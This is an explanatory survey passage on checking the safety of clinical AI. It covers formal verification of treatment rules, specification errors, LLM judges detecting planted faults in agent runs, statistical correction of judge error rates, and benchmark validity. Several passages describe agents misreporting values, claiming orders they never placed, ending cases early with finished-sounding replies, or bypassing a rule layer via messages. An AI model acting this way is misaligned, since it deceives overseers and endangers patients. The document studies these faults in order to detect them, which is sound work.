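| Stroke | Omits the diastolic limit | A patient with a dangerous diastolic pressure gets alteplase |

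These are the sort of slips a tired programmer makes, though the exercise can't show how common they are in hospital software.

The infant rule has 1,696 possible inputs (53 ages in days times 32 combinations of five yes-or-no findings), so each test result apparently enters the rule only as "high" or "not high". If so, the proof doesn't cover the step that turns a laboratory value into one of those labels. If a programmer typed 40,000 instead of 4,000 as the limit for the neutrophil count, the error would cause the same unsafe discharge, and the proof would still hold.

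### How much a perfect score shows

The solver answered all 612 cases correctly, which is good evidence that the verifier translated the rules into logic correctly. On problems this small, a solver will give the right answer if the translation is correct and it has enough time. The score doesn't show that a solver was needed, because enumeration had already settled every case.

Solvers are more useful for rules with too many inputs to enumerate, and CIV-Bench contains no such rules. A builder could extend the benchmark by planting violations in much larger rule sets and running each counterexample to confirm the violation. Safe verdicts would be harder to check, though a second solver could help if a different person translated the rules for it. Larger rule sets would also show how often the solver fails to reach a verdict, which never happened in the published results. Basu and colleagues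 acknowledge that verification takes more computation as the number of possible states grows.

The comparison with random testing also favors the solver. Basu and colleagues describe 1,000 uniformly random inputs as representing current practice, but competent testers choose inputs with the rules in mind, testing boundaries and making sure that each rule fires at least once. A tester who saw that the software closes an item after four quiet visits would write a test with four quiet visits. Random testing could also have used more inputs. At the speed in the table, a million would take about four seconds, less than GPT-5.5 took to read one case. The 43 misses may therefore be weak evidence of how a good test suite would perform.

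During the study, the verifier briefly had a dangerous fault. When the solver ran out of time, the verifier reported that the property held, giving a false-safe verdict instead of "unknown". Basu and colleagues found the fault because they had correct answers to compare with. A hospital that verifies its own rules usually won't have them, but it can still test for this fault by giving the verifier a problem too hard for the time limit and checking that the result is "unknown".

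Basu and colleagues predicted that the solver would find more violations than the other methods, but they report that it did not find more than the frontier judge. They argue that the methods still differ in the kind of evidence they produce. A judge that has been right 832 times may be wrong about the next set of rules, whereas a proof covers every input to the rules being verified. In their view, a better model would make fewer mistakes but still provide no guarantee.

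This argument is good for safe verdicts but not for unsafe ones. Once someone has run a counterexample and seen the fault, it doesn't matter whether a solver, a model or a physician suggested it. All of GPT-5.5's counterexamples were genuine. A safe verdict has no counterexample to run. GPT-5.5 missed none of 612 violations, which by the rule of three is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.5% on similar cases. That rate might be acceptable for a flu vaccine reminder but not for a rule about alteplase. The solver's guarantee also depends on the software around the solver, which is where the timeout fault was.

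A sensible approach would be to have a model look for faults in a new set of rules, since it can also explain the faults in plain language, and then have a solver formally verify the corrected version.

### Proving the wrong property

A program that never recommends alteplase meets the stroke specification, just as a chatbot that gives no advice avoids giving harmful advice. To exclude such a program, the builder needs a second specification requiring that the program recommend alteplase for every eligible patient without a contraindication.

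A verifier compares a program only with its specification, so it does not detect when the specification itself is wrong. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used 182 examples from an existing benchmark in which the specification and the written requirement disagree, and all 182 programs pass verification. Experts also write faulty specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark of 161 programming problems and found arguably wrong specifications in 80, all written by people. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding.

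Another difficulty is that many clinical rules are conditional. Doctors can often lower a stroke patient's blood pressure and then give alteplase. A rule that uses the admission reading would still block the drug after the pressure had come down, while a rule that uses the latest reading would allow it. Either rule can satisfy "no alteplase at or above 185/110", depending on which reading the specification refers to. Basu and colleagues had a physician write their specifications, and they describe specification errors as the risk that remains after a proof.

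### Two readings of the same text

If two people read the same guideline and write the same formal rule, there is some reason to trust their reading. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested whether language models agree in this way on the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials. One model wrote a specification from the criteria in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Another wrote a program from the same text to decide who could join the trial. The verifier then checked whether the program matched the specification for every possible patient.

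In an early version, both models started from the same list of extracted facts, so they had little opportunity to disagree, and the proof succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each model had to read the original text instead, agreement fell to 59.3% with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles. The newest pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on 34.4% of the documents and contradicted each other on 42.7%. Some contradictions were small, such as "over 18" against "18 or over", but in one trial the first model required patients to be at least 18 and the second required them to be under 18.

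GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent on longer criteria. Its outputs agreed with each other on 78.6% of documents with one to three numerical limits, but on only two of the 13 documents with eight or more.

One of the successful proofs was worthless because it only compared the specification with itself. The second model had found no limits in the text, so its program called the specification and returned the result, which the verifier accepted.

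Part of the disagreement comes from the experiment's design. Maji told the first model to read literally and the second to consider what the trial's organisers intended, so the two could reasonably differ. Nobody established which reading was right, and most of the models were small, so the results are a poor estimate of how often a strong model misreads a guideline. They do show that a verified program can rest on one of several readings, and that readers can't tell this from the proof.

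### Finding ambiguous rules

The same kind of disagreement can be useful if it is found before anyone relies on the rules. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) built a system called VERIMED and applied it to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement into logic five times, and a solver checked whether the translations were equivalent. If they weren't, the solver gave an example of a situation in which two of them produced different results.

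Twelve of the 64 requirements produced more than one reading. For example, two requirements set limits for detecting air in the blood at flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL per minute. The translations disagreed at exactly 200, where both limits could apply. A model then reworded the ambiguous requirements until all five translations matched.

The matching translations show that Claude interprets the new wording consistently, but not that the wording is what the machine's designers meant. An engineer still has to decide which limit should apply at 200 mL per minute, but the solver has narrowed a vague worry about wording to that specific question.

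Hall and Eiers also planted a fault in each requirement in turn. One requirement called for a disconnection and an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and its faulty version required the opposite. The solver found no contradiction between this version and the other 63 requirements, nor did it find one for any other planted fault. A set of rules can therefore be proved consistent even when one of them requires the opposite of what it should.

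VERIMED detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each faulty requirement with the original. This would be useful when a hospital updates a rule it already trusts, but not when the rule was wrong from the start. Hall and Eiers also note that their method handles time poorly. A requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped" becomes a statement about the current moment, so the proof wouldn't exclude a pump that starts again.

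### Checking a specification

One way to check a formal specification is to translate it back into plain language. In Amster and colleagues' tool, one model describes the specification in English without access to the original requirement, and a second model compares the description with the requirement. If the first model had the requirement, it might describe that instead of the specification. On the Dafny examples, the tool's average accuracy on matching and mismatched pairs was 93.1%, compared with 88.9% for a single model given both texts and the same hints. None of the examples were clinical, and in a version of the test with other judges, the benefit nearly disappeared for the strongest judge.

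Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, also turn the English description back into logic and use a solver to compare the two formal versions. This catches errors introduced during translation, but it can miss an error in the first step. If the first translation drops the diastolic limit, an accurate description of it will lack the limit too, as will the second formal version, so the two versions will match. Someone still has to compare the description with the guideline.

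Clinicians who don't read logic can do this with example patients. For the stroke rule, a builder might show them patients with blood pressures of 184/109, 185/109 and 184/110, one with a missing reading, and one whose pressure has fallen since admission, then ask which should get alteplase. The missing reading matters because some software stores a blank as zero. Zero is below both limits, so the simplified rule would recommend the drug without violating its specification.

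### From the rules to the whole system

A rule layer often gets its facts from a language model, and the system is then only as reliable as the model's reading. One example is the guardrail for mental-health chatbots in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026). Two trainee clinical psychologists defined four checks on a chatbot's replies. One check requires a reply to someone in crisis to include 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers. The rules use 16 facts about the conversation. The Z3 solver proved seven properties of the rules, and a program also checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

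Fifteen of the 16 facts come from Llama 3.3 70B, which answers questions such as whether the user mentioned a means of suicide. If it can't tell, the rules default to the more dangerous answer. Lyu and colleagues tested the guardrail on 500 prompts that sound risky but that a majority of filter models had judged harmless. After the team revised the rules and reworded the questions to Llama, the guardrail blocked 16.0% of replies, up from 6.0%. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes, so most of the increase came from the reworded questions, which the proofs did not cover.

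The guardrail let only 56 of the 500 replies through unchanged, and Lyu and colleagues consider it unready for real users. On another set, where they could compare it with the psychologists' labels, it wrongly required a crisis number in 39 of 81 conversations. The same Llama model, acting as an ordinary judge, did so in 23. But a developer can trace each of the guardrail's mistakes to a particular fact or rule, which is much harder with a judge's overall verdict.

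Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, kept the rules fixed to measure how much the inputs matter. They wrote lung cancer guidelines as a program that assigns each patient to a treatment scenario. When a small language model supplied the facts in a structured form, the program's choice matched the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases. When the model supplied a free-text summary and its own estimate of the cancer's stage, agreement fell to 24.7%. With identical facts and the correct stage, the program outperformed models that applied the guideline themselves, matching the clinicians in 79.9% of cases compared with 59.5% for the best model-based attempt.

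A model can also be used after the rules have been applied, as in VerClin, which Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*. A program works out which guidelines apply to a patient, other models screen the matches, and GPT-5.2 writes the reply. GPT-5.2 is instructed to follow the accepted guidelines, but nothing checks whether it did. Fan and colleagues are careful not to claim a formal guarantee of safety, but a buyer might infer one from the word "formal" in the title.

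VerClin scored 74.4 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 69.9 for GPT-5.2 with ordinary document search. This is evidence that explicit rules can improve answers, but it isn't verification. The guidelines came from benchmark rubrics, and Fan and colleagues corrected the system using its failures on the benchmarks they report, so they describe the results as fitted to those benchmarks. The formal part also relied heavily on a model to judge conditions that the program couldn't resolve, and the score fell by 8.7 points without that model.

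An agent may also be able to bypass the rules. If the rule layer inspects only medication orders, for example, the agent could still write "give alteplase now" in a message to a nurse. The solver's version of the rules may differ from the deployed code, or programmers may change the code after the proof. Builders can catch some of these problems by running the solver's counterexamples as tests on the live software whenever it changes, and by using state checks on the complete system.

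Once a solver has verified the stroke rule, a builder has little reason to test hundreds of combinations of blood pressure and haemorrhage. The test cases can instead cover what the proof leaves out, such as a chart with two conflicting readings or a scan report with "no haemorrhage seen" in one paragraph and a small bleed described in the next. If the model that extracts data from the chart misses the contraindication in 2% of patients who have one, the verified rule could still recommend alteplase for those patients.

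## Measuring and correcting the scorer's errors

Measuring how often a scorer misses unsafe outputs requires many unsafe outputs, and real ones are scarce. Benchmark builders can create more by fault injection. They take a run verified as correct, introduce one clinical error, such as a dose ten times too high, and have the scorer judge the original and the faulty copy separately.

### Paired discrimination

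The share of planted errors a scorer catches can be misleading by itself. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on a simulated customer-support desk, and one small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs. It also flagged all 100 correct ones. Paired discrimination allows for this by subtracting one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their originals flagged

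A scorer gets 1 if it flags every faulty copy and no originals, and 0 if it flags both at the same rate, whether that rate is 100%, 0% or 50%.

A judge that sees only an agent's final report can't distinguish a faulty run from a correct one if both end with the same report. Suppose an agent orders potassium without first looking up the patient's potassium level, then reports that it has placed the order. A correct run would end with the same report. If the judge has a 40% chance of flagging one run, it has a 40% chance of flagging the other, so its expected score, the difference between the two rates, is zero. A better model or prompt can't change this, because the report doesn't show whether the agent looked up the potassium level.

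A judge can flag many faulty runs without detecting the faults. In Mohammadi's experiment, a judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the original runs just as often. Rerunning the same model and prompt on newer software lowered the rates to between 20% and 26%, but the judge still flagged faulty and original runs equally often.

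Instead of paired discrimination, Fox et al. and Farrow et al. report the share of pairs in which the faulty version scores worse, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 and doubling the result converts this share to paired discrimination. HealthBench's rubrics got 0.599 on the errors that Farrow et al. planted, which is a paired discrimination of about 0.20.

Good pairs are hard to make. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so a builder can't assume that an expert's version is correct. When they tried to plant omissions by removing a fact completely, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

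### 416 faulty runs in a medical record

Neda Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions* (November 2026) applied this design to clinical agents. Two agents each made two attempts at 315 tasks, the 300 in MedAgentBench and 15 new ones about replacing potassium or magnesium. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-checking program, which verifies details such as the patient's identity, the dose and any required blood tests. Where no suitable run existed, Ghafouri scripted one from the benchmark's reference solutions. This produced 193 correct runs, 56 of them scripted.

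Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of one of eight types. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that judges weren't simply reacting to the editing. Six open-weight language models judged every run at four levels of evidence. The table shows their average results when the prompt told them to check each step:

| Evidence shown | Discrimination when the error leaves the answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
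|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's requests to the record system | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Asking the judges for one overall verdict instead made little difference. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and still could not tell correct runs from faulty ones. Their discrimination across all the errors was 0.75 when they had the full trajectory and step-by-step instructions.

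Judges that saw only the answer did no better when the error changed that answer. An answer that gives a potassium level of 3.9 looks as plausible as one that gives 3.1, and the judge has no record to compare it with. Missing evidence may also explain the false alarms, since a judge that can't see whether the agent checked the potassium level may assume that it didn't.

Adding the agent's reasoning lowered discrimination for misreported values by 0.18. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

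The best judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, each reached 0.81. MedGemma 27B, the medical version of Gemma 3, reached 0.73 and passed four of the nine most dangerous overdoses, which no other judge did with the same evidence. The study did not test leading proprietary models, which might do better.

Mohammadi also varied the judge's instructions and found that they matter as well as the evidence. When a judge was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all the faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. When it was given every step but told to judge only the reply, its discrimination on those faults fell to 0.69. Neither instruction made it check the reply reliably. When told to check each step, it always flagged one invented promise to the customer, but flagged three others in only 1 of 42 runs.

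### Which scorer catches which error

Ghafouri also ran the benchmark's grader and the rule checker on the faulty copies:

| Planted error | Faulty runs | Grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
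| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order claimed but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| **All errors** | **416** | **91%** | **71%** | **87%** |

The grader caught 91% of the errors but passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, because it examines only the order, not the steps before it. It also depends on reference answers, which nobody has for a new patient. The rule checker and the judges don't need reference answers, and together they caught 97% of the errors. The checker had no rule about codes, but the judges caught every wrong code. For each type of error except misreported values, either the checker or the judges caught every error, so the 3% they missed were all misreported values.

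The 97% is weak evidence of how many correct runs the combination would reject, because the grader and the rule checker selected the correct runs, which makes their false-alarm rates on those runs zero by construction. A fair test would need correct runs that clinicians chose independently. The judges' false-alarm rates may also be too low, because runs that satisfy two strict programs are probably easier to recognise as correct than ordinary ones. Of the 34 correct runs with a medication order, 32 were scripts.

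The severity ratings are also weak evidence. Ghafouri assigned them by rule, and no clinician reviewed them. Only 12 errors had the highest rating, and nine of those were overdoses, which most judges catch easily. This may be the only reason the judges did better on the most severe errors.

Planted errors can also differ from the ones agents make. Mohammadi planted early stops, in which an agent ends a case before finishing the work, and a judge that checked each step caught 44 of 50. A real agent working through the same kind of cases stopped early 13 times, and the judge caught six. Unlike the planted versions, the agent's replies sounded as if the case were finished.

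### Correcting a reported rate

A benchmark builder who knows a scorer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can use simple algebra to correct the measured unsafe rate. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results.

Suppose a scorer flags 10% of a system's outputs, with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. These are the rounded figures for Gemma 3 27B with the full trajectory. The flagged outputs are the unsafe ones it caught plus the safe ones it flagged wrongly. If u is the true unsafe rate, then:

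0.10 = 0.85 × u + 0.03 × (1 − u)

u = (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03) ≈ 0.085

The estimate is 8.5%, so the raw figure was too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For this scorer, misses and false alarms cancel out when 16.7% of outputs are unsafe. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 16.7% and too low when it is above.

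When unsafe outputs are rare, most alarms are false. For 100,000 outputs, the same scorer would give:

| True unsafe rate | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,500 | 2,700 | 76% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 4,250 | 2,850 | 60% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 850 | 2,970 | 22% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 85 | 2,997 | 3% | 3.1% |

Ghafouri reports slightly better shares for this judge, 63% at a 5% rate and 25% at 1%, apparently because the calculation used the unrounded 2.6% of correct runs that the judge flagged (5 of 193). In the last two rows, making the system ten times safer lowers the reported rate only from 3.8% to 3.1%, so the reported rate is a poor measure of rare harms.

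### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction treats the two error rates as exact, but they are estimates. If 5 of 193 correct runs raised false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. The corrected unsafe rate would be about 11% at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end.

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction lowered the estimated HIV rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were consistent with a rate near zero or one of 9%. Most of the uncertainty arose because only 32 people without HIV had taken part in the study of the test's accuracy.

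Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for this. In simplified form, the variance of the corrected rate is:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + u² × S(1 − S)/a + (1 − u)² × F(1 − F)/b] / (S − F)²

Here *r* is the share flagged among *n* outputs, and *u* is the corrected unsafe rate. *S* is the sensitivity, measured on *a* unsafe outputs, and *F* is the false-alarm rate, measured on *b* safe ones. When *u* is 8.5%, the sensitivity term has a weight of 0.007 and the false-alarm term a weight of 0.84. With 1,000 outputs, 100 labelled unsafe outputs and 200 labelled safe ones, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 12%. Doubling the unsafe labels barely changes the interval, while doubling the safe labels narrows it to between 5.5% and 11.5%. A builder estimating a low rate should therefore also have clinicians label many safe outputs.

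A poor scorer is hard to correct because the formula divides by S − F, which measures how well the scorer separates unsafe outputs from safe ones. If a judge flags 60% of unsafe outputs and 50% of safe ones, a reported rate of 52% is corrected to 20%, and one of 54% to 40%. If the judge flags both equally often, as it does when the error can't be detected from the evidence, the divisor is zero and the formula can't be used.

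The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a true rate. If the scorer with a 3% false-alarm rate flags only 2% of outputs, the estimate is −1.2%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this happens often. Rounding up to zero doesn't show that the system is safe, because the false-alarm rate may be lower for this system than for the outputs used to measure it.

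*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no failures in conversations with agents that handle transactions, and argues that nobody could bound the true failure rate without independent human labels. If labels showed that such a judge catches a fifth of failures, zero flags in 1,000 outputs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

When two systems are compared, a judge may also be better at spotting errors in one system's outputs than in the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Measuring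 the error rates separately for each model removed this false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

Fiedler got better results with PPI++, a method that starts with the unsafe or incorrect rate in a human-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. If the judge is weak, its verdicts have little influence and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by too much (14.9 points).

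Error rates measured on planted faults also need care, because they depend on which faults were planted. Gemma's 85% sensitivity reflects Ghafouri's mix of errors, which included 60 of most types. If an agent's real errors were mostly misreported values, which the six judges caught only 49% of the time on average, a 10% flag rate would mean about 15% of outputs were unsafe, not 8.5%. Planted faults are useful for finding which errors a scorer misses, but a builder needs labels on the system's own outputs to correct a published rate.

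### Scorers that measure different things

The correction requires a single reference standard, but benchmarks often use different ones. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's November 2026 crossed evaluation paired the prompts of five general safety benchmarks with all five scorers. The median standard deviation of a model's estimated unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed.

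Rankings also changed, mostly in the middle. The safest model always ranked between 11th and 13th, where 13th is safest, excluding results from a scorer that flagged almost everything. Meditron3, a model adapted for medicine, moved across six positions depending on the combination. A hospital choosing between medical models could therefore get different answers from two benchmarks, even if both used identical prompts.

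Some of this variation arises because scorers define "unsafe" differently. One scorer required specific harmful details, while another flagged anything that raised an ethical concern. The scorer with the stricter definition gave more stable results across prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points compared with 13.9. Benchmark builders can't use sensitivity and false-alarm rates to correct for such differences until someone decides which definition fits the benchmark's claim. Builders of clinical benchmarks could test the effect on a small scale by scoring the same answers with two rubrics and publishing both results.

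### Combining scorers

The simplest ways to combine two scorers are to fail an output if either flags it, or only if both do. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls these rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". Suppose each scorer catches 80% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The first rule then catches 96% of unsafe outputs and fails about 10% of safe ones, while the second catches 64% and fails 0.25%. If both scorers miss the same unsafe outputs, the first rule catches only 80%.

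Language-model judges tend to miss the same things. Combining all six of Ghafouri's judges raised discrimination only from 0.81 to about 0.85. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on general language tasks and found that the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective number of cases also works for judges:

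9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges therefore carried about as much information as two independent ones. Majority voting was at best 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and on one set of questions it was 6.5 points less accurate. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time on the main set.

Combining a program with a judge usually adds more, because they fail for different reasons. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, counts violations that a program can verify and uses a judge for the remaining runs. Suppose a program proves that 4% of runs are unsafe, and a judge with the 85% and 3% error rates flags 6% of the rest. The corrected rate for the rest is (0.06 − 0.03) / 0.82, or 3.7%, and the total is:

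0.04 + 0.96 × 0.037 ≈ 7.5%

This calculation requires the judge's error rates on the runs that the program did not mark as failed, and those runs may contain subtler errors. *ScopeBench* therefore presents the corrected figure as a secondary analysis, alongside the verified minimum and the uncorrected total.

A builder could assemble a combination for a clinical agent like this:

1. List the errors in the coverage plan and the evidence that would reveal each one. The log of lookups reveals a skipped blood test, but a judge can recognise a misreported potassium level only if it also sees the record's response.
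2. Assign each error to the most exact scorer that can see this evidence. Use a program where a rule settles the matter, a judge where the meaning of free text matters, and a clinician where neither is reliable.
3. Ask clinicians to confirm a set of correct runs, without using any of the scorers to select them. Plant each type of error in copies, add harmless edits, and run every scorer on all of them.
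4. Compare the scorers on each type of error. Remove a scorer from any type where its discrimination is close to zero, and don't pay for another judge that misses the same errors.
5. Choose a rule for each type. One flag should be enough for an error that could kill someone, while a minor error with many false alarms may need confirmation from another scorer.
6. Treat the whole combination as one scorer. Measure its error rates on clinician-labelled outputs from each system, then publish the raw and corrected rates with a confidence interval.
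7. Ask clinicians to read a random sample of the outputs that passed every scorer. If they find no unsafe outputs in 300, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe share of passed outputs is about 1%. If they do find an error, add it to the list and plant more like it.

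## Comparing benchmark scores with performance in real care

A builder who has corrected for the scorer's errors knows roughly how often a system gives unsafe answers to the benchmark's cases. Criterion validity is the extent to which that rate predicts what happens to patients. To test it, researchers score several systems on the benchmark, measure the same systems in conditions closer to real care, and compare the results. They often summarize the comparison with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the systems rank in the same order both times, −1 if the order reverses, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

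Benchmark scores can be compared with a system's performance on real records, its performance with real users, or patients' outcomes. Records are the easiest to use because a researcher can run several systems on the same old notes without affecting anyone, but they don't show how people would act on the answers. Studies with real users can show this, including whether users misunderstand or ignore the answers. Patients' outcomes are closest to what a safety claim is about, but serious harm is rare, so measuring it takes many patients.

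Researchers often compare benchmarks with other benchmarks rather than with performance in real care. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) checks its rankings of medical models against ten outside benchmarks, including some based on people's preferences. Wu and colleagues found that NOHARM scores correlated only moderately with existing benchmarks. These comparisons are useful, but scores on two benchmarks can correlate simply because both use tidy, complete cases.

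### Exam questions and hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues argue that builders should validate benchmarks the way psychologists validate tests. Their example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. Researchers compared its scores with diagnoses from a standard interview and checked whether answers to its question about suicide predicted later attempts and deaths. Others have studied how doctors' licensing scores relate to their later careers, but those studies don't provide evidence about models.

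To show that such a check is feasible, Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each one, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten notes in which a physician had listed that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions and on the matched patients:

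| Model | MedQA | Hospital notes | Hospital notes, where the MedQA answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Llama 3 ranked second to last on MedQA but first on the hospital notes, while GPT-4 ranked second on MedQA and second to last on the notes. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.04, though Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation as modest. GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer on the hospital notes, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to about 0.1.

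The last column gives each model's accuracy on notes whose matching MedQA question it answered correctly. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct answer adds little information, because these figures are only 1 to 14 points above the overall accuracy on notes. This comparison understates the effect, since the overall figure already includes the notes matched to correct answers. If both columns cover the same notes, Orpomed was right on 38% of notes when it had answered the matching question correctly and on about 11% when it hadn't. For GPT-4, the figures were 29% and 26%. Some models' exam answers therefore helped predict which topics they would handle well, even though total scores didn't help in choosing between models.

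Alaa and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and it has clear limits. With only seven models, the true rank correlation could plausibly be between about −0.8 and 0.7, so MedQA might still be a fairly good guide. All the notes came from one institution. Matching on the answer alone can pair a textbook case of pneumonia with a patient for whom pneumonia is one of many diagnoses. The reference standard is what the physician wrote, so a model that suggests a different but equally good drug may be marked wrong. The experiment also measures only knowledge and does not weight errors by harm.

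It also offers possible reasons for the mismatch. MedQA tests diagnosis more than treatment, and the hospital notes contain many more medical concepts, a lot of them irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also supplies a list of possible answers, and all the models did worse when that list was longer.

Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run public benchmarks alongside their own records and publish only how well the two agree. No patient data would leave the hospital, and developers could see which benchmarks agree with the records at the most hospitals.

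### What people do with the answers

Hospital notes can't show how patients use a chatbot. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues studied this in a randomised trial. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 people took part online. Doctors wrote scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to identify the likely condition and choose a next step, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. One group used a language model, while the control group used traditional methods, such as online searches or their own judgement.

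The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Raman and colleagues report these results:

| | Identified the condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | 34% | 44% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. The second column matters as much as the first, because safety depends heavily on whether someone seeks care in time. The models alone were right about the next step only 56% of the time, and a benchmark that scored only the diagnosis would have missed this weakness.

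Participants often didn't know which facts to give the model. Someone might mention a headache, for example, but not how suddenly it began. Small differences in wording produced very different answers. The replies also often mixed good and bad advice that participants couldn't tell apart.

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to estimate what contributed to the 61-point drop in accuracy from 95% to 34%. When the models got a single message written by a participant instead of a doctor, accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. In a conversation with several messages, it fell to 64%. The other 30 points are the gap in accuracy between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The first two drops could change in size if the analysis took them in a different order, and Raman and colleagues don't expect the same split elsewhere.

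The trial only approximates real care, because the participants were acting out a scenario. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might panic. The trial also used older models than those in use in late 2026, and the newer models may be better at asking for missing facts. The 34% figure is therefore a poor estimate for current chatbots, but the trial shows how much a benchmark can leave out when it scores a model's answer to a complete description.

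Simulated users could in principle reproduce the first 31 points of the fall. They would have to write as patients do and omit what patients omit, but language models playing patients tend to be too uniform. Simulated patients may also need to include irrelevant detail, as the hospital notes do. If that detail affects which model does best, a simulated patient who knows only the relevant facts could produce the wrong ranking.

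The remaining 30 points are harder to reproduce because most benchmarks stop at the chatbot's last reply. A benchmark builder could have the simulated user choose a next step and score that choice, but the score would only be as good as the simulation of human decisions. Alaa and colleagues point out that a simulation is also a constructed test and needs validating. One way is to give the same scenarios to people and simulated users, then compare which facts they disclose, what they decide, and whether the chatbots rank in the same order with both.

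### The gap between knowledge and practice

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025. It classified 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a misleading measure of clinical readiness.

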